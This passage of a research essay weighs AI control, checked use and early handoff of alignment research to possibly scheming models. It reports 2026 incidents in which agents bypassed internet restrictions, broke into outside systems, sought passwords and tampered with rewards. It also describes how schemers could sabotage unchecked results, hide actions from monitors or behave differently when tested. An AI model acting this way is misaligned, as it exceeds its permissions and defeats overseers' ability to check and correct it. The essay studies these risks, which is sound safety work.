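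He accepts that early systems could have a 2 to 20 per cent chance of scheming successfully. He thinks most of the danger comes later, and that control research does little to reduce the total because it concentrates on early schemers. His claim is a judgement based on how companies behave now, and he does not measure how often slop would fool them.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, one of the main proponents of control, replied in the comments that Wentworth had described control's limitations reasonably well. But he was not convinced that it should get less than about 20 per cent of safety research effort. He thought stopping early schemers from escaping or massively sabotaging research was plainly valuable, though he had not justified a numerical estimate of how valuable. He also counted getting useful research from schemers as part of control, and said his group had mostly studied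 how to prevent sudden catastrophes because that was simpler.

Eight months later, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had found where they disagreed but had not debated it. Wentworth expects scheming in early systems to be unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

### A calculation with two phases

One commenter put numbers on Wentworth's model and came to a different conclusion. The commenter assumed a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe in the early phase and a 99 per cent risk in the later one. If a future that survives both phases is worth 1,000 units, the expected value is

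1,000 × (1 − early risk) × (1 − later risk)

The commenter then supposed that an extra billion dollars would halve the early risk if spent on control, or reduce the later risk by one percentage point if spent on alignment.

| Extra spending | Early risk | Later risk | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 99% | 9 |
| Control | 5% | 99% | 9.5 |
| Alignment | 10% | 98% | 18 |

Spending on alignment gains 9 units and spending on control gains half a unit. The commenter still recommended funding both, because even half a unit would be worth far more than a billion dollars. This argument counters the claim that control isn't worth funding, but the same numbers support Wentworth's view that most of the value comes from work other than control.

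The difference comes almost entirely from the assumption that the later risk is 99 per cent. The commenter justified the effects of spending by supposing that each billion dollars roughly doubles the odds of surviving one phase. Doubling the odds nearly doubles a 1 per cent chance of survival, but raises a 90 per cent chance only to about 95 per cent. If the later risk were 50 per cent, alignment spending would gain 150 units and control spending 25, so the ratio would fall from 18 to 6. If both risks were 10 per cent, the gains would be equal.

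The calculation also assumes that control has no effect on the later phase. But one purpose of control is to let developers use AI for alignment research. If control spending also led to research that lowered the later risk from 99 to 98.9 per cent, the gain from control would rise from 0.5 to about 1.45 units. If misleading research instead raised the later risk to 99.1 per cent, the expected value would fall by 0.9 units, more than control gains by halving the early risk.

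Under these assumptions, the value of early AI systems depends mainly on whether their research makes the later phase safer. Refusing their help would be a large loss if the research does make it safer, but a benefit if the research makes developers overconfident.

### Why sabotage is worse than error

Wentworth may be right that honest error is more common than sabotage, but an act of sabotage is likely to do more damage. Suppose a laboratory's staff thoroughly check 95 of every 100 results. If errors fall at random, an honest error has a 5 per cent chance of being in an unchecked result. A saboteur who knows which results the staff will check can choose an unchecked one every time.

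*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) describes a similar gap in a mathematical model of organisations that rely on automated checking. In one illustration, an organisation misses 8.8 per cent of errors on average but 78.5 per cent at its worst moment. The average is a fair guide to honest errors, which happen at any time, but a strategic attacker would wait for the worst moment. The model does not include such an attacker, and its evidence comes from medicine and aviation.

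Training can push honest errors towards the places where reviewers are weak, which makes them partly resemble sabotage, but nothing directs them to where they will do the most harm. An honest model will also usually help find mistakes if asked, as the AI reviewers did in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. A schemer could stay silent about a fault it had noticed, or introduce the same flaw into several pieces of evidence so that they seemed to confirm each other.

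Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that automated researchers can subtly sandbag, so developers have some reason to take deliberate underperformance seriously. The finding doesn't show how often a model would sandbag unprompted. Scheming would also make Wentworth's problem worse, because people would be trying to separate good research from slop with help from models that were working against them.

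### Starting with work that people can check

Each of these objections applies more to some kinds of research than to others. Carlsmith would start with work that people can check by experiment or proof, then use that work to improve how they judge the rest.

Automated researchers could run many experiments on scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge work they would struggle to judge alone. They could also study what happens inside models, and whether a model that behaves well on tasks people can check also behaves well on tasks they can't.

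Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build an alignment MVP without major conceptual advances that nobody can test. Combining the experimental results into a risk assessment may take little enough conceptual work that people can do most of it themselves.

Bowkis and colleagues are less confident about that last step. Many scalable oversight methods split a hard question into easier ones, but experts still disagree on some of the parts. Existing methods for combining the answers don't work well when the answers' uncertainties are correlated. Developers could instead train agents on easier tasks and hope the skill carries over, but if they can't judge the harder task, they can't directly measure whether it has.

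Even experiments involve judgements that are hard to check. An agent that tries to provoke bad behaviour in a model must decide which behaviour to look for, how to set up the situation and how to interpret what happens. Mathematics has a similar limit, since a correct proof shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions but not that the assumptions describe a real AI system.

Much of the research that Bowkis and colleagues recommend has answers that people can check. They suggest testing whether non-experts with AI help can reach the right answer on problems that experts can already judge. They also suggest testing agents on finished research projects that are too recent to be in their training data. In another proposal, one team hides errors in a collection of papers and a second team tries to find them with help from agents.

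Developers are most likely to lose something valuable by refusing to use AI for research of this kind. Agents can do much of the engineering, the experimenters know the right answers in advance, and the results would show how far to trust AI on harder questions. A developer that bars its models from this work also delays finding out whether it could safely use them for more.

People know little about how well alignment researchers currently catch such errors. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes a plan to give safety researchers faulty AI work without warning them and see whether they notice. Its author has since decided that the plan mostly doesn't work as designed and is no longer seriously pursuing it, but thinks a similar plan might work.

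## When might handing over early be safer than more checking?

People need time to check what AI models have done, and a less careful rival may overtake a company that waits for these checks. If the rival then builds a dangerous system, the company's caution will have done little good. Greenblatt and Stastny of Redwood Research think a company in this position might do best to hand over to its AI models while they are still fairly weak.

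### Handing over to weaker models

Greenblatt and Stastny think that if a developer is in a great hurry and can't get more time, its best strategy is likely to be a full handoff to models only slightly above the minimum capability needed to take over safety research, put the results into practice and make strategic decisions. They state this view without arguing for it, since their essay is mostly about how to make a handoff go well.

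The models wouldn't have to be perfect. The hope is that a sufficiently aligned and sensible first generation would make its successors more aligned and more sensible, and that each generation would do the same for the next. Greenblatt and Stastny suggest the research ability and judgement of top human safety experts as a reasonable target for the first generation. They are fairly confident that something like this self-correcting process exists, but they don't know how hard it would be to start. If it started well, they think the AIs would have perhaps a more than 90 per cent chance of managing the remaining risks, even with only about a month of lead time left.

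They prefer weaker models mainly because they expect them to be less likely to scheme. People can also supervise weaker models more easily during training, and a thief or dishonest insider could do less harm with them. A developer that trains a model too capable to control might also deploy it even after learning that it was scheming.

Greenblatt and Stastny doubt that greater speed is a good reason to wait for a more capable model. A model with a top expert's abilities might already run more than 30 times as fast as a person. People would probably need at least a few months to make any handoff safe, and a faster model wouldn't shorten that time much. After the handoff, the first models could decide for themselves whether they needed more capable ones to finish the job.

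The essay mostly assumes that somebody has already dealt with scheming. It also assumes that nobody has tampered with the training data and that the models don't behave differently when they notice they are being tested. Greenblatt and Stastny say that avoiding scheming is a large part of the difficulty, so their case for early handoff doesn't apply directly to a model that may be scheming.

Passing tests is weak evidence that a developer has met these conditions. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) cites Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Mythos Preview. The model mentioned being tested in about 1 per cent of transcripts, but probes of its internal workings found signs that it recognised this in 29 per cent. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed these internal signals, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. These results show that a model's good behaviour can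 depend partly on recognising a test, though they don't show that this model was scheming.

Greenblatt and Stastny warn that a rushed handoff "poses huge risks" even setting scheming aside, and say that getting more time for safety work would be far better. They recommend a rushed handoff only when a developer's other options look worse.

### Two risks and three decisions

A simple model of the argument, published in 2026, shows why the other options might look worse. In the model, a company has good intentions, ordinary human failings and a lead of 1 to 12 months. Its AIs seem capable, and tests have found nothing seriously wrong with them. They may be broadly aligned or schemers that have passed the tests.

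The company wants to minimise the combined risk of a rival causing a catastrophe and of losing control of its own AIs. To reduce the danger from the rival, it must do a lot of work that is hard to check. It has to find ways to train trustworthy successors, negotiate with the rival and with governments, and keep its own leaders well enough informed to know whose advice to trust. It doesn't have enough people to do all this in time.

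The company makes three decisions, and each involves a trade-off.

| Decision | What more of it gains | What more of it costs |
|---|---|---|
| How long to train larger AIs | Better research and strategic judgement | Less time for everything else, and AIs that are better at scheming and probably more inclined to it |
| How much of the remaining time to spend on testing | A lower chance of using a schemer | Less time for the AIs to do the work |
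| How closely to check the AIs in use | Protection even if they are scheming | Less work finished |

Testing makes the company less likely to use a schemer, but a schemer that passes is as capable as before. Checking can stop a schemer from taking over, but it can't make the schemer do good work, so a company that contains a schemer may still fail to deal with its rival.

### A hundred times too much work

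In the central example of the two-risk model, the rival is three months from the point at which its AIs would start to improve their own software very quickly. To prepare, the company needs research that would take people 25 to 125 years. Finishing it in three months means working 100 to 500 times as fast.

AIs might achieve this after a handoff. They might think 50 times as fast as people and get three times as much done by working round the clock. Replacing 1,000 human researchers with 100,000 AIs might add only another factor of 10 to 20, because returns diminish as the workforce grows. Together, these factors give a speedup of 1,500 to 3,000 times, so the AIs could lose most of the gain to slow experiments and still be fast enough.

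Checked use would be much slower. If the company wanted a scheming AI to have no more than a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, people would have to follow the AI's reasoning, read its research and learn its new techniques, which is roughly as hard as doing the work. With the best methods for helping people judge AI research, checked use might give a tenfold speed-up. At that rate, the company would complete two and a half years of work in three months, which is a tenth of what it needs in the easier case and a fiftieth in the harder one.

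Some invented probabilities show how this affects the total risk. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the AI is scheming. A schemer always causes a catastrophe after a handoff, but only 5 per cent of the time under checked use. Its research is worthless in either case. The rival causes a catastrophe 60 per cent of the time if the company's work is unfinished, and 10 per cent if it is finished. An honest AI always finishes the work after a handoff, but under checked use it finishes only if a tenfold speed-up is enough.

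A handoff then carries a total risk of

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19 per cent

If the company needs a hundredfold speed-up, the risk under checked use is

0.1 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.6) + 0.9 × 0.6 = 60 per cent

If it needs only a tenfold speed-up, an honest AI finishes in time, and the risk under checked use is

0.1 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.6) + 0.9 × 0.1 = 15 per cent

| Speed-up needed | Handoff | Checked use |
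|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 19% | 60% |
| 10 times | 19% | 15% |

In the two-risk model, handoff is much safer than checked use when the company needs a hundredfold speed-up, but checked use is slightly safer when it needs a tenfold one. The model's range of 100 to 500 for the required speed-up is an acknowledged assumption that doesn't follow from anything else in the model, and the true figure might be only 10.

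The result also depends on how dangerous the rival is. If the rival would cause a catastrophe less than 18 per cent of the time even with the company's work unfinished, checked use is safer in both rows. A company that exaggerates the danger from its rivals could therefore wrongly conclude that handing over early is safer.

Early handoff also requires relatively weak AIs to do an enormous amount of work. Thomas Larsen, Greenblatt's co-author on the alignment roadmap that accompanies *AI 2040: Plan A*, guesses that AIs just capable enough for a handoff would speed up AI research 5 to 100 times. This is his 80 per cent range, and he says he is pretty uncertain about it. Most of the range is below the speed-up that the example requires. If their speed-up fell short, the first AIs might have to build faster successors almost at once, and the company would depend on them to do that safely.

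### How delay leads to larger models

In the earlier illustration, a safety team did less research because it waited before using AI. A company that delays a handoff may also end up using a different AI that is harder to trust.

Suppose a company has six months to do research that would take people 50 years, so it has to work 100 times as fast as they would. Its current AI can work that fast, but the company distrusts it and spends three months on further tests. The company now has to work 200 times as fast, which is beyond the current AI. It spends six weeks training a larger one, which leaves only six weeks for the research, so it has to work 400 times as fast. Nobody has tested the new AI, and it is more capable than the one the company distrusted.

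The company can test the new AI and fall further behind, train a still larger one, or use the one it has and hope it is safe. Each delay leaves less time, which pushes the company towards a more capable AI that it has even less time to examine.

Training may not even produce a much more capable AI in the time available. Lermen cites estimates that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, and that algorithms improve enough to halve the computing power needed for a given result every eight months. If both trends continue, effective computing power doubles in

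1 / (1/7 + 1/8) = 3.7 months

That is longer than the lead in the three-month example. A company could avoid this limit only if its AIs were already speeding up its capabilities research, which would probably speed up its rival's research too.

Greenblatt and Stastny worry that companies will drift into putting off preparations for a handoff while they keep building more capable models, because a handoff sounds more frightening than training another model. But they would welcome a slowdown in capabilities that gave people more time to prepare.

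A company could also avoid the spiral by improving its AIs' judgement on conceptual questions without making them more capable in general. A smaller AI might then be good enough for a handoff, leaving more time to test it. Companies may neglect this kind of training because customers can't easily tell which AI gives better advice on a question that will take ten years to settle.

In the two-risk model, such training reduces the danger from the rival even if the company changes nothing else, because the AIs get more useful work done. It reduces the danger of losing control only if the company responds, for instance by using a smaller AI. If the company instead keeps training until a fixed date, the AI may become a better schemer. If the company never hands over, people's ability to check the work will limit how much gets done, so better judgement would add to the danger without adding much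 useful research. One reader of the model pointed out that an AI might have bad goals without realising it. Teaching such an AI to reason more carefully about hard questions could lead it to discover those goals.

### Does checking set the pace?

The case for handing over early depends on people being unable to check the AI's work fast enough. If checking a piece of research takes a tenth of the time a person would need to do it, the same number of people can get through checked research at most ten times as fast as they could do it themselves, however fast the AI is. For a hundredfold speed-up, a person would have to check ten years' work in about five weeks.

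The fraction varies widely between kinds of research. People have little left to check when a program can score each attempt, as one did for the agents that repaired known faults in AI models. But they may need almost as long to check a new argument about the safety of superintelligence as to write one, especially if they suspect the AI is trying to mislead them.

One estimate in the AI 2040 roadmap gives a figure for safety research as a whole. If AI speeds up the labour in AI research and development c times, the estimate assumes that it speeds up safety research by

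s = c^0.6

If AI research sped up threefold, safety research would speed up by a factor of 1.9. If AI research sped up fifteenfold, the factor would be 5.1. At Larsen's upper figure of 100, the formula gives about 16, although the roadmap uses it only for the range from 3 to 15. That roughly agrees with the tenfold speed-up from checked use in the two-risk model. But both figures are guesses by people who think about the problem in similar ways, so their agreement adds little evidence.

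Lermen imagines 10,000 AI agents that each produce about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, or about a trillion a day in total. A thousand people reading full time would get through about 100 million words a day, so the agents would produce roughly 10,000 times as much as these people could read. If computing power kept growing at its recent rate, the ratio would reach about a million in four years.

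People don't need to read all of it, though. The head of a laboratory doesn't read everything her researchers write in their notebooks. Good summaries and occasional close inspection might be enough if the AIs were honest, but if they might be scheming, the company would need to trust whatever wrote the summaries. Lermen points out that a reliable AI overseer is one of the things alignment research is trying to produce. He also expects people to check less carefully after the first few rounds of results turn out to be sound, as they do with other kinds of automation.

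Lermen argues that the volume of work makes automating AI research dangerous in itself, and that it could end with a misaligned system nobody can correct. He does not conclude that developers should stop checking. People's inability to keep up supports handing over early only if the company can't slow its AIs to a pace people can follow.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) show in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* how little anyone knows about this question. They define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow the gap by giving researchers more time and better tools for review. AI agents also leave detailed records of their work, and a company can monitor them continuously, which human staff would not accept.

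Automation could also make research harder for people to check. Agents may produce more results than people can review, or use mathematics that few people understand. Researchers who no longer write code themselves may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes. A company might also employ fewer researchers once AIs can do the work, leaving fewer people to check it.

Chan and colleagues found little data on which of these effects is stronger. For example, nobody outside the companies knows how often human reviewers miss AI errors. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies review past work to see how well oversight performed, and record how researchers divide their time.

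We could use such records to test the case for early handoff directly. If reviewers were fully occupied while finished research waited for review, checking would be the bottleneck. If reviewers were mostly waiting for experiments to finish, a handoff would save much less time, because an experiment takes just as long whether or not a person checks the result. Until companies publish such records, we have good reason to think that checking limits conceptual research, but we can only guess how much.

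### What early handoff gives up

A catastrophe after one month is worse than one after six because it rules out any rescue in the five months between, but the two-risk model counts them as equally bad. During those months, governments might intervene, the companies might agree to slow down, or the rival might run into trouble on its own. If each month brought a 5 per cent chance of an event that removed the danger from the rival, the chance over five months would be about 23 per cent.

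In the illustration, that would cut the rival's 60 per cent risk to about 46 per cent. The total risk under checked use would still be far above the 19 per cent from a handoff. The objection would therefore weaken the case for handoff without defeating it, though it could easily defeat it if the rival were less dangerous or the AI more likely to be scheming.

The argument also holds only if a responsible company is in the lead, and there may not be one. A company that wants to race could use the case for early handoff as an excuse to stop checking and skip the months of preparation that Greenblatt and Stastny consider essential. Its leaders might also use the AIs to seize power. Chan and colleagues warn that automation could leave decisions about dangerous AI to a few people with little oversight, and a handoff would remove many of the employees who might have objected.

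We also don't know whether weaker models are less likely to scheme. Bad goals may come from badly designed training tasks and grading mistakes. Larger models might learn from fewer examples, and developers could then design and grade each one carefully. In that case, the larger model could be the safer choice.

A model that recognises a test isn't necessarily scheming, and the evidence is mixed on whether more capable models recognise tests more often. Lermen cites research which found that, among openly available models, larger ones did. But in automated audits of Anthropic's models, the small Haiku 4.5 and the much more capable Opus 4.7 each mentioned being in a test about 9 per cent of the time, while Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview did so about 1 per cent of the time.

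Greenblatt and Stastny also warn that a model capable enough for a handoff may not be weak. Some of the work after a handoff would be in fields with very little data, so the model might need to learn from a few examples as well as top experts do. But a model that learned so efficiently could also train on far more material than any person could study in a lifetime, and might quickly become superhuman in most fields. Greenblatt and Stastny tentatively think AIs could make up for lacking this ability with more data and their other advantages. If this is wrong, a developer can't reduce the danger much by choosing the least capable model that could do the work.

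The risk of theft is a reason to hand over early. If a company trains a more capable model and a rival steals it, the company may lose much of its lead, and the danger from the rival will arrive sooner.

### The roadmap's advice when scheming remains possible

The AI Futures Project's alignment roadmap says that, by default, a company with a short lead should pause once its AIs reach the minimum capability for a handoff, and spend most of the lead making them trustworthy. Greenblatt and Larsen add that the company should save some of the lead for the AIs to use after the handoff. The company should pause for longer if it finds more reason to suspect scheming, and for less time if rivals are catching up. This leaves no clear answer for a company that has both strong suspicions and a close rival.

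If the company finds that its methods for ruling out scheming don't work or work too slowly, Greenblatt and Larsen would have it turn to methods it has good reason to trust without repeated testing. The most promising is to build AIs that can do difficult reasoning only in text that people can read, so that they can't scheme without showing it.

If the company catches an AI scheming, it should reconsider how it is using its AIs, tell the public and keep records that outsiders can verify. It should also use the evidence to argue for an international slowdown. Greenblatt and Larsen think that governments may still fail to act, and that companies should prepare for a world in which they keep catching their AIs misbehaving and keep deploying them anyway.

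The roadmap also describes alternatives to a handoff. The company could keep its control measures and build the most capable AIs that those measures can contain. These AIs could help it gain time, for example by developing better ways to verify an agreement between countries. The company could also try to build computer emulations of human brains, which could work as fast as AIs without raising the same doubts about their goals. Greenblatt and Larsen guess, with very low confidence, that building emulations would take three to five years even with an enormous effort, so this option is almost hopeless for a company with a lead of months.

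Or the company could stop building more capable models, let its rivals overtake it, and put all its resources into safety research, offering the results to whichever company was ahead. Giving up its lead would also signal to governments that the danger was real. Greenblatt and Larsen doubt that chief executives would agree to stop, or that rivals would use the research well. But they think it quite plausible that people will later see stopping as obviously the right choice.

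If a company's situation otherwise looks desperate, the roadmap calls it a "non-insane bet" to drop control measures before the handoff, hope that the AIs aren't scheming, and use the time saved to prepare for the handoff. This would make more sense if scheming seemed unlikely and keeping the control measures took up much of the remaining time.

Greenblatt and Larsen expect most companies to build more capable models too quickly and keep people formally in charge for too long. People would then fall too far behind the AIs' work to check it, and the AIs would be running the research without anyone having decided to hand it over.

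## What did developers' restrictions on their own models in 2026 cost?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some work with their most capable models after AI agents exceeded their authority. Most of these restrictions lasted days or weeks. They delayed the training of new models, and staff often used the time to improve safety. Neither company has published an estimate of how much alignment research it lost.

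### OpenAI's long-running model

One of the restricted models was an OpenAI system built to work on its own for very long periods. It was a capable researcher. It disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry, and found a faster way to train a small language model. Several later record-holders in a public contest adopted that method.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reports that when staff began using the model internally, it often looked for a way round restrictions. Earlier models had usually given up when they met one. OpenAI's existing tests hadn't revealed the problem, and the company paused access.

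Staff then turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. They also built a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions and can interrupt it. They tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. The company restored limited access some weeks before publishing the account.

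OpenAI doesn't say when the pause began, how long it lasted or whether any alignment researchers had been using the model. The pause may have interrupted safety research, but it also led to the new tests. These were based on failures that staff had seen only because they were using the model, so a developer that had refused to use it would have missed those failures.

### The August training pause

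In July, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Separately, OpenAI found early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might be able to attack many well-protected computer systems without a person guiding each step. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, describes how OpenAI responded.

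Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a limited form of code execution, then decided case by case what else could resume.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and on 1 September the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company locked away the weights of the research model that had done most to cause the July incident.

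Astra had played no part in that incident, and OpenAI slowed Astra's development because of what the model could do. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a leading company committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. OpenAI worried that criminals might use Astra as well as that the model might act without permission, so the delay doesn't show how far the company distrusted Astra itself.

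The first restriction depended on what a model could do during a run, whatever the purpose of the research, so it presumably stopped some alignment experiments too. But when OpenAI began moving its work with Astra to more secure environments, it moved safety and alignment research first. It also continued smaller training runs and evaluations to study how its models behaved. The strictest and longest limits applied to the training of more capable models, which is the opposite of one-sided distrust.

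OpenAI says the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gives no separate figure for safety research. It does estimate one continuing cost. Monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the AI activity it covers, so a team with a fixed computing budget can run only

1 / 1.2 = 83 per cent

as much AI work as it could without monitoring. If research output fell in proportion, the team in the earlier illustration would do about 3.3 units a month instead of 4, compared with 1 if it refused AI help. Monitoring would then cost it less than a quarter of what refusal would. The real cost would be higher if staff spent much of their time on false alarms, and OpenAI says the computing cost itself varies a good deal.

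### The September pause and how it ended

On 20 September, an agent in a training run bypassed OpenAI's restrictions on internet access. The company stopped that run and later paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Inference means running a trained model. OpenAI said it would never resume training the model involved, and that the wider pause would last until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested its defences further.

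OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that some of its agents had acted beyond their instructions on US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) connects the two, but OpenAI attributes the pause to the incident of 20 September in its report. The company told reporters that it expected to have to pause again as AI developed.

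OpenAI's restrictions directly stopped a kind of safety research because they covered evaluations, which OpenAI uses to find out what a model might do. OpenAI mentioned no exemption for alignment work in its statement.

Some safety work with AI agents continued. Before lifting the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says the company used its strongest models for these tests. OpenAI therefore relied partly on the kind of model it was restricting to decide when the restrictions could end.

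This is a form of checked use, because staff can reproduce any flaw that an agent reports. But they can't tell whether it has found others and not reported them. Outside reviewers help with this. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified the fixes.

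OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models on 1 October, but didn't disclose this until 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's figure of 11 days, which counts from 20 September, when OpenAI stopped the first run. The wider pause began later and may have lasted only about six days.

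### Anthropic's halted evaluations

On 30 July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported another incident from its own tests. Anthropic had no standing promise to stop work after such an incident. In February, according to Axios, it had withdrawn a commitment to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control.

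Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reports that the company halted external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its internal ones. Both had resumed by the end of August under stricter rules. Anthropic also paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments (sets of tasks together with the software that runs and grades them) for several weeks. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the time of the post, but some environments still needed manual review or better monitoring.

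The halt to evaluations stopped safety research as well as risky activity, because outside testers use these evaluations to measure how dangerous a model is before its release. Anthropic doesn't say how many tests the halt delayed or whether any results came too late to influence a decision.

Meanwhile, other safety work grew. Staff built a system to detect and block escape attempts during evaluations, and searched records of recent tests for earlier attempts. Anthropic also trained a model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could cheat, to find out whether this would make it behave worse elsewhere. In simulated tests, the model attacked other computer systems and tampered with its own rewards. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, didn't misbehave as much.

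In these tests, a second AI model made up every tool's responses, so the model under study never touched a real system. Researchers can therefore study some dangerous behaviour even when a company has barred its models from using real tools. But Anthropic suspects that in the real incidents its models had persuaded themselves that the systems around them were simulated, and a simulated test may not show what a model does when it is wrong about that.

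### The engineers Anthropic moved in April

Anthropic's largest transfer of staff came before these incidents. In early April, it began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, partly because it expected well-resourced attackers to target its new model, Mythos. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers left pre-training or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

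The known losses were therefore in products and capabilities research. Safety may have gained staff overall, although securing a company's computers isn't alignment research. Anthropic also says the effort took priority over other work, including research, where necessary, but doesn't say whether that research included any alignment projects.

In February, Anthropic also discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after seeing signs that the model was learning to exploit its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments. Anthropic suspects that this work prevented more serious incidents, but it can't show what would have happened otherwise.

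The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August, Anthropic disclosed an internal model it had no plans to release, which is a different kind of restriction. Keeping a model from customers needn't reduce safety research, because the company's own researchers may still be able to use it.

### Did the developers find scheming?

Neither company attributed these incidents to scheming. OpenAI blamed the July incident on its agents cheating to score well, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission and adopting goals from one another. Anthropic's preliminary explanation was that its models reasoned their way to convenient conclusions and were reckless in pursuing a narrow task. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly thought that OpenAI had trained its long-running model not to give up, and that the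 model treated the limits of its environment as another obstacle.

Unlike a schemer, these agents misbehaved during tests, mostly to complete their current task, and OpenAI's long-running model was sometimes open with its user about getting round a control. The closest behaviour to scheming was in July, when some of OpenAI's agents stopped their own tasks and sought access and passwords that might help the group. That is a kind of power-seeking, but it doesn't show that the agents had earlier behaved well as a strategy.

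The incidents don't rule out scheming either. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Representative Casar points out in a letter to the company that the earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Checks that miss reckless behaviour would probably also miss a model that carefully hides its aims.

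The cause of the distrust also affects how long a restriction has to last. When an agent gets through a security gap, the developer can close the gap, test the repair and resume work, as OpenAI did within 11 days. A developer that suspects scheming can't test a repair in the same way, because a model that was still scheming would also behave well afterwards. The pauses of 2026 therefore probably understate how much alignment research would be lost if a developer stopped using a model until it could rule out scheming.

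### What did safety researchers lose?

No safety researcher, inside or outside the two companies, appears to have said publicly that these pauses slowed their work. The complaints on record are about access to evidence. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, and Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to the company about reports that it had restricted independent auditing. Such limits can weaken outside research, but a company could impose them without pausing anything.

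A rough calculation suggests how large the loss could have been. If OpenAI's alignment researchers had the gains in value of 1.4 to 2 times that METR's survey found, and lost all AI help for 11 days, they would have lost

(1.4 − 1) × 11 = 4.4 days to (2 − 1) × 11 = 11 days

of unaided research. This may be too high, because the September pause applied only to the most capable models and researchers may have been able to use others. It also leaves out experiments on the paused models themselves, which nobody could do by hand.

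The pauses may even have increased the amount of research that people can finish before a dangerous system arrives. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models as well as using them. If the halt in training delayed the dangerous system by the full 11 days, the safety team would gain 11 days of unaided work. If a rival built the system first, or OpenAI later made up the lost time, the team would gain less or lose more than it gained.

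To measure the effect, a company would have to record which safety projects needed a restricted model, when each one stopped and resumed, and what the staff used instead. It could then compare those projects with similar ones that didn't need the model. If the first group finished nine days late on average and the second two days late, the pause probably delayed the first group by about seven days. The company would also need to record the safety work that the pause made possible, how long the pause delayed the next model, and whether anyone had to decide on a release before the late results came in.

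## At what probability of scheming does refusing a model's help raise risk?

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* warns that if the first automated researchers are misaligned, developers will at best face "enormous opportunity costs" because they can't trust their best tools, and at worst will trust them foolishly. A developer that distrusts an honest model loses the same opportunities. To compare that danger with the danger of trusting a misaligned model, the developer has to weigh each by its probability.

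### The break-even formula

Let p be the probability that the model is scheming. If the model is honest, using it instead of refusing lowers the risk of catastrophe by g percentage points, because its research makes later systems safer. If it is scheming, using it raises the risk by h points. The expected change in risk is

p × h − (1 − p) × g

Using the model is safer than refusing when this is negative, which means p × h < (1 − p) × g. Adding p × g to both sides gives p × (g + h) < g, so the condition is

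p < g / (g + h)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. It is 50 per cent if the harm a schemer would do equals the benefit an honest model would bring, and 10 per cent if the harm is nine times the benefit.

Doctors face the same problem when deciding whether to treat a patient who may not be ill. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) describes a formula that Pauker and Kassirer devised for this in the 1970s. Under this formula, the doctor should treat if the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + r), where r is the harm of not treating a sick patient divided by the harm of treating a healthy one. If we replace disease with scheming and treatment with refusal, r becomes h/g and the threshold becomes g/(g + h).

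Doctors often can't put numbers on how bad each mistake would be, so Nixon and colleagues rearrange the formula. For a given p, treatment makes sense only if r is above (1 − p)/p. In one of their cases, a patient has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and a 6 per cent chance of developing them. Antibiotics would make sense only if failing to treat her were at least 16 times as bad as treating her needlessly, which Nixon and colleagues doubt. In the same way, a developer that puts the probability of scheming at 2 per cent should refuse the model's help only if a schemer would add more than 49 times as much risk as an honest model would remove.

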